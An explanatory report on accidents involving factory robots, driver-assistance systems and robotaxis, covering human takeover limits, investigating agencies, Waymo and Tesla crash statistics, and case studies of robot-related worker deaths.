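# Accidents with self-driving vehicles and factory robots, and the limits of human oversight

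## Which machines are these, and what are people expected to do about them?

Industrial robots, driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles are machines that move under the control of software in places where people work, walk and drive. All three have injured and killed people. In many of these accidents, a driver, test operator, maintenance worker or person at a control desk could in principle have stepped in. How much that person could actually do depended on the kind of machine and where they were in relation to it.

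### The machines

The typical industrial robot is an arm fixed to a factory floor. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older chapter of the technical manual of the US workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), defines such robots as programmable devices that move parts or tools through variable programmed motions. A controller, essentially a computer with a power supply, runs the program and drives the joints. The arm ends in a gripper, a welding torch or some other tool. A worker usually sets up the motions with a portable control unit called a teach pendant, and the arm then repeats them. The current edition of the chapter, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, describes the motion as predictable so long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. But it adds that programs tend to be complex, and that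 some movements happen so rarely that a worker standing nearby may not expect them.

In the classic design, the arm cannot sense people. Its sensors only detect things needed for its task, such as the position of a joint or the arrival of a part. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the machine was in automatic mode. Cleaning it triggered the sensor's signal, and the arm resumed its program and struck the worker.

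Protection therefore depends on keeping people away from the arm. The robot moves inside a guarded space called a robot cell. A gate into the cell normally has an interlock, which stops or blocks the machine when someone opens the gate or guard. Before repairs, workers are supposed to cut the machine's energy supply and physically lock it off, a procedure called lockout. Collaborative robots are the exception, because their makers intend them to work directly with people.

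A mobile factory robot carries loads around a plant and has no place for a driver. It navigates on its own, using sensors to detect obstacles so that it can steer around them or stop. Some mobile robots also have an arm. Where these robots share aisles with workers, a fence cannot protect the workers, and their safety depends largely on whether the sensors detect them in time. OSHA lists the hazard that the robot might drive into someone, as any other vehicle might.

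On the road, the important distinction is between helping a driver and replacing one. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within specified operating conditions, with or without a person in the vehicle. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, use these systems. Operating conditions (the industry's term is operational design domain) are the places, speeds, weather and situations for which developers designed the system. They can be very narrow. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary from the engineering body SAE International, gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more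 than 25 miles an hour.

When an automated vehicle cannot continue safely, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. It may stop in its lane or pull over to the shoulder, depending on what has failed and where. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that this approach assumes a vehicle that moves less poses less risk. That assumption is reasonable for a car with a broken sensor, but much less so for one that has stopped in front of an ambulance.

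SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 means no driving automation, and includes cars whose only automation is a momentary intervention such as emergency braking. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. At level 3 it does all of the driving but needs a person ready to take over on request. At level 4 it needs nobody, because it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but it can drive only within its operating conditions. Level 5 removes that restriction. Levels 2 and 4 matter here because most of the driver-assistance systems in the accidents are level 2 and robotaxis are level 4.

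The levels describe how a system's designers divided the work, but people do not always behave accordingly. A driver who has stopped watching the road at level 2 still has the role of driver. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart for the public, says "you are driving" when driver support is engaged, even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. This rule establishes who is responsible, but not whether a person in that position can do what the role demands.

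### Where the responsible person is

**In the driving seat.** This group includes ordinary drivers using driver assistance and safety operators, whose job is to watch the automated system in a test vehicle or robotaxi and take over when needed. Both can see the road as well as any motorist, but they mostly have to infer from the car's behaviour whether the software has registered a hazard and will respond. They can take full control because the steering wheel and brake pedal are within reach.

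Takeover time is the time from a request or a visible hazard until the person has control of the machine. A level 3 system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request. A driver using a level 2 system has no such allowance. SAE International expects drivers who use assistance to monitor both the road and the system without waiting for an alert, so their takeover time starts when the hazard comes into view. At 45 miles an hour a car covers about 20 metres every second. In 2018 a test vehicle of the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The federal accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the safety operator looked back at the road about one second before impact. A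 person in the driving seat may thus have only about one second to respond, even when a hazard is detectable several seconds ahead. The report links the operator's long distraction to automation complacency, the decline in a person's monitoring of an automated system that has been reliable.

A worker who is programming, cleaning, repairing or unjamming a robot stands beside it or inside its workspace, and is usually also the person in danger. The worker sees the arm from close up, sometimes from a bad angle, but does not see the next line of its program. Even deliberate commands can go wrong. OSHA describes a common confusion in which a worker tells the arm to go left and it moves to the worker's right, because the robot hangs overhead or faces the other way.

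A worker's control over a robot depends on the machine's mode and on who else is near the controls. During teaching, the programmer should hold the pendant and control both the robot and the equipment around it. A repair worker without a lockout may have no control at all. In another of OSHA's cases, a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm hit the hand of the person servicing it.

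OSHA's guidance limits an arm to 250 millimetres (10 inches) a second during teaching. At that speed it takes a little over one second to reach somebody 30 centimetres away, which is enough time for an alert person with room to step back. The limit does not apply in automatic operation, when the guards are supposed to keep everyone out. An arm moving at, say, two metres a second would cover half a metre in a quarter of a second, which leaves no realistic chance of reacting. Factory safety therefore relies much more on stopping the machine before a person enters than on the person's reflexes.

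A person at a remote control centre watches monitors showing what a vehicle's cameras and other sensors send over a wireless network. They can control the vehicle in two main ways, which news coverage often confuses. In remote assistance, the person answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle directly. SAE International gives an example of remote assistance in which a car has stopped for a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car that it may proceed.

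In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) review the terminology and find it badly inconsistent, with different writers using the same term for different tasks. Some of the work they review also distinguishes remote intervention, in which a person overrides the automated system without driving, for example by starting a safe stop or switching the system off. Remote monitoring means only watching and assessing the incoming data, so if a company says only that humans "monitor" its cars, readers can't tell whether those humans can stop one.

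The time available differs just as much. A remote driver of a moving car has the same few seconds as a driver in the seat, minus any network delay. A remote assistant often has longer, because the vehicle may already be stationary and remains responsible for avoiding a collision. But SAE International defines remote assistance as event-driven, meaning that it begins when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. If the software misses a hazard, it will not request help, and an assistant who comes in only on request will not learn of the hazard before the crash. Time can also be short when the vehicle is stationary. Tandon and colleagues note that emergency crews make decisions within seconds, and that they are delayed when they have to go through a remote assistant to move a driverless car.

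Fleet staff check that self-driving vehicles are fit to go out, dispatch them, arrange help when one gets into trouble, deal with the police and take vehicles out of service. Regulators are less involved in daily operations. Neither group watches the road in front of a particular car, but both have logs, complaints and crash reports from many vehicles, and may notice a pattern that no single driver could see. A company can then change the software in every car or withdraw the whole fleet, and an authority can press for a correction or restrict operation. Neither can act in time to stop a crash that is about to happen. They work to prevent later crashes, over days at a company and typically over months at a regulator.

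### Who investigates, and what their words mean

Four US federal bodies supply much of the evidence about these accidents, and each uses a vocabulary that is easy to misread.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major road, rail and air accidents and is independent of the Department of Transportation. Its main product is a statement of probable cause, to which it can add contributing factors and safety recommendations. The board does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars parties from using its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. It also cannot order anyone to make changes, and NTSB's *The Investigative Process* lists advocating for its recommendations as the last step of an investigation.

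The NTSB explains in *Media Resources*, its guidance for journalists, that a preliminary report appears about a month after an accident and contains only facts, with no analysis or cause. The final report can take one to two years. The public may therefore know quite precisely what a vehicle did in a recent crash but have no official explanation of why.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates road safety. It looks for defects across a type of vehicle, while the NTSB explains individual accidents. A formal inquiry usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, which means the agency has seen enough reports to want to know more, not that it has found a defect. The agency can then close the case, or the evaluation can lead to a recall or to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical study. NHTSA's *Resources Related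 to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the evaluation and 18 for the analysis, so a case that goes through both can take more than two years without missing either target. An older set of NHTSA slides gave targets of four and 12 months.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect. For driving software, it is usually an update sent to the fleet, so owners may not have to take their cars to a garage, and the company may have finished the work before it files the paperwork. Manufacturers must by law notify NHTSA of safety defects and provide a free remedy, and most do so without a formal investigation. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019 and oversaw 966 recalls, but needed only 88 formal investigations. The absence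 of an investigation is therefore weak evidence that a product has no defect.

If incidents continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate. On 6 November 2026 it opened one on the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had been passing stopped school buses. Waymo had completed its software remedy on 17 November 2025, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date.

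In factories, OSHA sets and enforces workplace rules, including the one on lockout, and its inspectors can cite employers they believe have broken them. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) is a research institute without that power. Its *Robotics in the Workplace* points readers to NIOSH's fatality reports, which examine individual deaths and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. These reports can describe a fatal arrangement of machine, guard and task whether or not anyone broke a rule.

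## How often do they harm people, and are they safer than human drivers?

Industrial robots kill roughly one or two workers a year in the United States, according to the most careful count. That count is probably too low, and nobody has turned it into a rate. Only Waymo has published data on enough driverless miles for a solid comparison, and its robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The comparison covers only city streets, and even Waymo has not driven enough miles to show whether its robotaxis also have fewer fatal crashes.

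### Deaths and injuries in factories

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths over 26 years. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, used a federal census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. Because the census has no separate code for robots, he searched its accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Of the 41 deaths, 83% involved stationary robots, and in 78% the robot struck the worker while operating under its own power. At least 24 of the workers died during maintenance on the robot.

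An earlier NIOSH count is higher although it covers fewer years. Business Insurance reported that the institute's researchers had found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, but did not explain how they had counted them. They may have included deaths that Layne excluded, such as those where something other than a robot killed the worker and the description mentioned robots only as part of the worker's usual job, but this is a guess.

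Layne thinks that his count of 41 deaths is probably too low. A search for "robot" misses an accident if the person who described it wrote "manipulator", and the descriptions were short before 2011. There is only weak evidence that the risk per robot fell. His totals barely changed from one five-year period to the next while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, but he counted only American deaths, and nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the machines.

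The main source on injuries is *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. It identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them and caused 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Mobile robots were involved in 30% of these accidents but only 17% of the deaths Layne counted. This may be because mobile robots had become more common by 2015–2022, the later of the two periods, or because they are more likely to break a leg than to kill.

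Employers have to file such a report only after a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye, so cuts, bruises and near misses do not appear. The narratives also lack detail, and the study recommends fuller ones. Neither study can show whether robots have made factory work safer overall, because robots also prevent some injuries when they take over a welding line or a press, and no database records those.

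### What companies must report about road crashes

Since 2021 a standing general order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance. The Verge Today (2026) explains that the duty applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. For automated driving systems, companies originally had to report almost any contact that caused damage.

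A third amendment relaxed the reporting rules in June 2025. Operators of automated driving systems no longer have to report a crash that caused only property damage below $1,000. Carmakers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) describes the changes as particularly favourable to Tesla and notes that safety researchers criticised the loss of public accountability. Waymo (2025) had to combine separate federal files from before and after the amendment. Counts of minor crashes from the two periods are not directly comparable. Injuries and airbag deployments remained reportable for robotaxis, so they are more reliable measures for tracking changes over time.

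The reports show what kinds of crash happen, but they don't include fleet mileage, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) analysed more than 2,500 reports up to July 2024. Most of the crashes caused minor injuries or none, and Tesla had filed the most reports. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of the driver-assistance reports mainly to the size of its fleet. That is the sensible explanation unless mileage data show otherwise.

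*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering 2,450 incidents up to August 2026, describes other problems with the crash reports. Towing does not reliably indicate a serious crash, because fleet operators tow a car whenever it cannot resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 for the other party's vehicle. The companies also write the accident narratives. Jang used a language model to classify these narratives and compared the results with the recorded contact points on the vehicles. In 26 crashes the contact points showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model's classification matched in only seven of them.

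### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers and updates it as new crash reports come out. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, which it calculates from police records and official mileage estimates. For this human benchmark, it leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

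| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three, where the benchmark predicts 58. Chance alone could move a count of three anywhere between roughly one and nine, so the true reduction might be as low as 85% or as high as 99%. The injury figure is more reliable because it is based on more crashes, about 183 against an expected 1,024.

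The reductions also vary with the type of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. In most of the rear-end crashes, other drivers seem to be hitting the robotaxis. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes across all companies, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas human drivers did both equally often. If driverless vehicles provoke some of these collisions by braking abruptly, that ratio makes the software look safer than it is, though Jang saw no sign of this in the data.

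Waymo's staff wrote the comparison, and the crash counts come from Waymo's own filings, so outside checks matter. The company publishes the underlying files, and its method has passed peer review. The newest peer-reviewed version it lists, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was again in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The current figures are based on the same method and cover almost five times the distance.

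The best independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Eric Teoh and colleagues judged which automated-vehicle crashes were serious enough that a driver would normally have called the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

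That result depends on a judgement about which crashes people would report. Jang applied a written rule to similar data and classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If the same proportion held for Waymo's driverless crashes, its rate would rise to about 1.6 per million miles, still about 60% below the human rate. The human figure is also incomplete. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* cites the IIHS's caution that about half of all crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

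The choice of city and outcome makes a bigger difference. Streetsblog USA (2026) gives the IIHS reduction as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, and inconsistent police reporting may explain part of the gap. Much of Waymo's advantage there comes from the human benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's own injury rate is similar in the two cities (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles).

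Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA calls this standard far too low. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, offers a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap. The study did not compare Waymo with careful drivers alone, which would be a harder test.

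About half of all driverless crashes involve an empty robotaxi, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag are down by as much as crashes that injure someone. This is fairly good evidence, so empty cars probably explain only part of the advantage.

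The comparison also applies only to the roads that Waymo has driven. Analysts object that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and the service areas get hardly any snow. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know". That is reasonable for automated vehicles in general, since most of the evidence comes from one company, but it is too sceptical about injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates.

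### What Tesla's zero injuries can show

Tesla's record is much harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla robotaxis in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. The news site Electrek had already criticized a similar crash rate in cars with a safety operator on board.

*Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* (Boshouwers) explains how Electrek calculated that ratio. Tesla had one crash per 55,000 miles, and human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which Electrek adjusted to 200,000 to allow for unreported crashes. The calculation probably overstates the difference, because the human figure counts crashes, most of which involve more than one vehicle, while Tesla's figure counts each Tesla that crashes. Waymo warns against this mistake, citing 5.9 million police-reported US crashes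 in 2022 that involved 10.5 million vehicles. Correcting for that alone lowers Tesla's crash rate to about twice the human rate. Tesla also had to report scrapes that a human driver might never mention. However, its safety operators presumably prevented some crashes, which would make its rate look lower.

The accident narratives could help separate scrapes from serious driving errors, but Tesla has withheld many of them as confidential business information. In February 2026 EVXL reported that Tesla did so in every crash report and that no other operator of automated driving systems did. The reports still show that most of the impacts were slow. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which its staff produced with AI and then edited, counts 43 robotaxi reports with a median speed before the crash of one mile an hour. It describes four Cybercab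 robotaxi crashes from August and September, including one in which the car drove into a water-filled pothole, but says that Tesla redacted the narratives of four crashes by test cars. Without a narrative, outsiders often cannot tell whether the car caused the collision.

In October 2026, Tesla claimed zero injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles since January. The figure excludes miles driven by test cars or with a safety operator aboard. In September, two test versions of Tesla's Cybercab were in crashes that caused injuries, according to AutoGuide.

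Even if a record of zero injuries is taken at face value, the true injury rate could be above zero. Suppose injury crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For Tesla's 3.11 million miles, that bound is about one injury crash per million miles.

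TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports Tesla's own estimate that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or about 2.9 per million miles. If that estimate is right, Tesla's record of no injury crashes is very unlikely to be luck. But Tesla's cars keep to slow streets and parking lots, so the estimate would be too high if it were based on busier roads. The record also doesn't show that Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have had about two injury crashes on average over that distance, and would have had none about one time in eight.

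In July, Tesla cited a clean record over 380,000 miles, as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By the same formula, that distance rules out only rates above about eight per million miles, well over the human rate. Live in the Future, a small website, calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same result. By 2 December Tesla was claiming 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether that included supervised driving. The formula can't be applied to the larger number until Tesla clarifies this.

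Comparing death rates requires far more driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. To show a rate below 1.10 with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death, or about 430 million with one death. Tesla's 3.11 million miles are just over 1% of the 270 million.

Waymo had driven just over 270 million miles by June 2026, but that does not settle the question. The calculation requires zero deaths, and it uses a national rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in its service areas, and it publishes no separate figure for them. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although companies keep changing the software.

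### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the SUV in front to cross the road.

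The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles an hour. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. After the impact, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. The NTSB describes no human involvement before the impact.

Electrek reported that Waymo claimed a human driver would probably have reacted more slowly and hit the girl at twice the speed. This is plausible because a car travelling at 17 miles an hour covers about 3.8 metres in half a second, so a small delay in braking greatly increases the speed at impact. Doubling that speed quadruples the energy. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, adds that many people speed in school zones, whereas Waymos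 keep to the limit.

But the claim comes from the company's own model, and the NTSB's preliminary account neither confirms it nor gives an impact speed. The claim also covers only how quickly a driver would have reacted, not how fast a careful driver would have been going. Children were arriving at school and a line of stopped cars blocked the view. Someone who recognised the danger might have slowed to 10 miles an hour, and braking from 17 takes nearly three times the distance. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) asks whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time.

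A smaller question is whether the car was speeding. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably was just before the crash, because the school zone has a limit of 15 miles an hour. The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet past the end of that zone, where the limit was 25. At a steady 17 miles an hour, the car would have left the zone only 1.6 seconds earlier, but the preliminary account does not give its speed in the zone.

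Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Her route bears on who was at fault, but drivers near a school have to expect children to cross outside the crosswalk. Waymo may well be right that its car braked faster than a person would have, but the car may still have been going too fast for the street.

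### Why a low average can hide a repeated failure

After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argued that people should judge these vehicles on data from millions of miles rather than on a viral video or an isolated incident. He is right when the question is whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but a lower overall injury rate wouldn't show that the software handles every situation acceptably.

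A rare fault has little effect on the average crash rate. Suppose Waymo's software had an additional defect that caused one injury crash every 50 million miles. That would mean about five more crashes over the distance driven so far, and the reduction in crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82.1% to 81.6%. Nobody would notice the defect in the overall figure, even if all five crashes happened in the same way.

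The figure leaves out some failures. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymos kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after several attempted fixes, and Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes Waymos repeatedly driving into construction zones. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways anyway. NHTSA is also looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, but none of those episodes caused an injury, so Tesla's figure remains zero.

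A human driver's misunderstanding of a school bus's stop signal affects only that driver's behavior, but every robotaxi running the same software may also make the same mistake until the company corrects it. To measure that risk, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many they passed. A car might encounter one only once in several thousand miles, so it could fail to stop every time and still have a lower crash rate per mile than the human drivers around it.

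## How do factory robots come to kill the people who work on them?

In most of the best-documented factory deaths, the robot seems to have carried out its program correctly. The worker had come within reach to deal with a problem, such as a badly adjusted sensor or a machine that had stopped. Some of these robots were already running when the worker approached. Others were standing still, and the danger was that something could restart them.

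### Entering while the robot runs

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, died on 25 January 1979 while fetching parts from a storage rack. One-ton transfer vehicles from Litton Industries normally did this job, but the automated inventory system had a problem that day, so Williams had to do it himself, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). He climbed to the third level of the rack, and the arm of a vehicle that was still active crushed him from behind.

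The vehicle would have stopped only if somebody had shut it down before he climbed in, or if it could have detected a person in the rack. Posch does not explain why the vehicles stayed on. Perhaps nobody saw a reason to stop them, since the fault was in the inventory system and the vehicles still worked.

The death of a die-casting operator in July 1984 is far better documented, because NIOSH researchers visited the plant about a month later. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) calls it the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, perhaps because the paper does not count Ford's transfer vehicle as a robot.

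The plant's hydraulic robot took each casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a trimming press. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate separated the robot from the workers, but the rails left a gap of 32 inches (81 centimetres) at one end and 19 inches (48 centimetres) at the other.

The operator was 34 and had 15 years' experience. At about 1 p.m. on a Saturday, he went over or through the rails, or walked through one of the gaps. He had an air hose with him, and several colleagues thought he wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The robot continued its cycle, and its rear end pinned him against a steel post. The company had installed this "safety pole" to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled against his body but kept pressing on his chest, because the controller was still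 driving it along its programmed path.

His heart and breathing stopped, and he died of brain damage five days later. The family did not permit an autopsy, but the coroner saw no crushing injuries and the X-rays showed none. This suggests that the steady pressure, rather than the force of the blow, killed him. If so, a quicker rescue might have saved him.

The interlock did not protect him because he could get past the barrier without opening the gate. The plant would have needed a barrier without gaps, or a controller that treated a stall as a collision and backed the robot away. One American manufacturer had already developed such a controller.

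Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor. He had finished the robot manufacturer's week-long course about three weeks earlier. Both the course and his colleagues had warned him not to enter during automatic operation. His colleagues' warnings also mean that people at the plant had seen him inside with the robot running, yet the gaps in the rails stayed open. Neither he nor the management had recognised the danger at the pole. He was inside because of his own behaviour, but being there was fatal in large part because of the layout. After the accident the company replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps.

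In March 2018 a 63-year-old worker died inside a robot cell after apparently fixing a fault. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, summarises OSHA's report. The worker entered the cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to test the adjustment. Three robots completed two cycles without a problem. During the third cycle, the worker entered the area of one robot. Its arm came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture for holding workpieces, where a probe pierced the skull.

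This worker very likely knew that the robots were on. The test also required them to run, because a robot without power can't show whether its sensor is working. The arm would have stopped only if a safeguard had responded when the worker went in, or if the operator had noticed and stopped the machine in time. The summary mentions neither, and it doesn't explain why the worker went in. The third cycle may have seemed predictable after two had run without a problem, but that is a guess.

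### Restarting with someone inside

On 21 September 2026 a robot at a food plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man in his forties when somebody restarted it. He died four days later. Press accounts agree that the robot had stopped because of a problem, but they differ on what happened next.

According to the police account in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the man and a colleague in his fifties went underneath a packing robot to inspect it. The colleague came out first and started the machine, wrongly thinking the man had come out too. Seol (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, gives another version, citing the police, the labour ministry and the food company Ottogi, whose affiliate owns the plant. In that version, staff were testing how the machine loaded export goods onto pallets. They stopped it, dealt with a fault and told the workers to leave. Whoever restarted it did not notice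 that the man was still tidying products on the pallet.

The two accounts also give different times for the accident and different dates for the ministry's stop-work order, so the details remain uncertain. If the first account is right, the person who restarted the robot had just been underneath it with the victim and made a wrong assumption. If the second is right, people were told to leave, but there was no effective check that everyone had. In either case, the robot would have stayed still if restarting it had required the victim's own action, such as removing his personal lock from the power supply.

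Sanderson and colleagues described similar accidents 40 years earlier. They listed four people killed by robots in Japan, two of them after a restart. One worker restarted a robot before he was completely out of the way, and it crushed him against a planing machine. Another died when a colleague started a welding robot without realising that the worker was within its reach.

### The disputed death at Dundee

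Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, died on 7 April 2025 at the carmaker Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. The plant was preparing to produce a new engine, and at about 1:15 a.m. Adams was working on an industrial washer for engine parts. A gantry, a robotic arm on an overhead frame, normally carried parts from a conveyor to the washer.

Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian report relaying the *Detroit News*'s account of the court documents, says two colleagues left Adams working alone while they took a break. One of them came back a few minutes later and found the arm pinning Adams to the conveyor. They called an ambulance, and they called a plant electrician to raise the arm.

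Adams's widow alleges in a lawsuit that the plant lacked proper guards and safe working procedures. Her central claim is that a special key had electronically bypassed the washer's safety mechanism, allowing Adams to work on the washer while surrounding equipment, including the arm, was not in a safe mode. The supplier, Fives Cinetic, replies that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures.

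The two positions are compatible, because using a bypass key during maintenance would itself be an unsafe procedure. They differ over who is responsible for it. The family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. A judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the lawsuit, but that ruling does not establish that the bypass happened.

The court documents also record that, two days before the accident, a worker reported that the gantry system had moved while in test mode. This could mean that the system malfunctioned or that test mode did not work as people at the plant assumed.

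White (2025) gives some support to the second explanation, though he is the labour editor of the *World Socialist Web Site*, a partisan outlet that is campaigning over the death. One worker told him that operators expected the gantry to be off during dry runs and did not know that a contractor had added new programming. A Fives Cinetic programmer speculated that the gantry had received a signal that the washer was ready for another part, and had come down as it would in production. If so, it carried out its program correctly, but the programmer had no data from that night and warned that restarting the control boards may have erased the fault history.

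Workers also told White that bypass keys were common at the plant and that, after the death, managers ordered staff to hand them in. Their accounts make the lawsuit's claim more believable but do not show that anyone had used a key on that washer that night.

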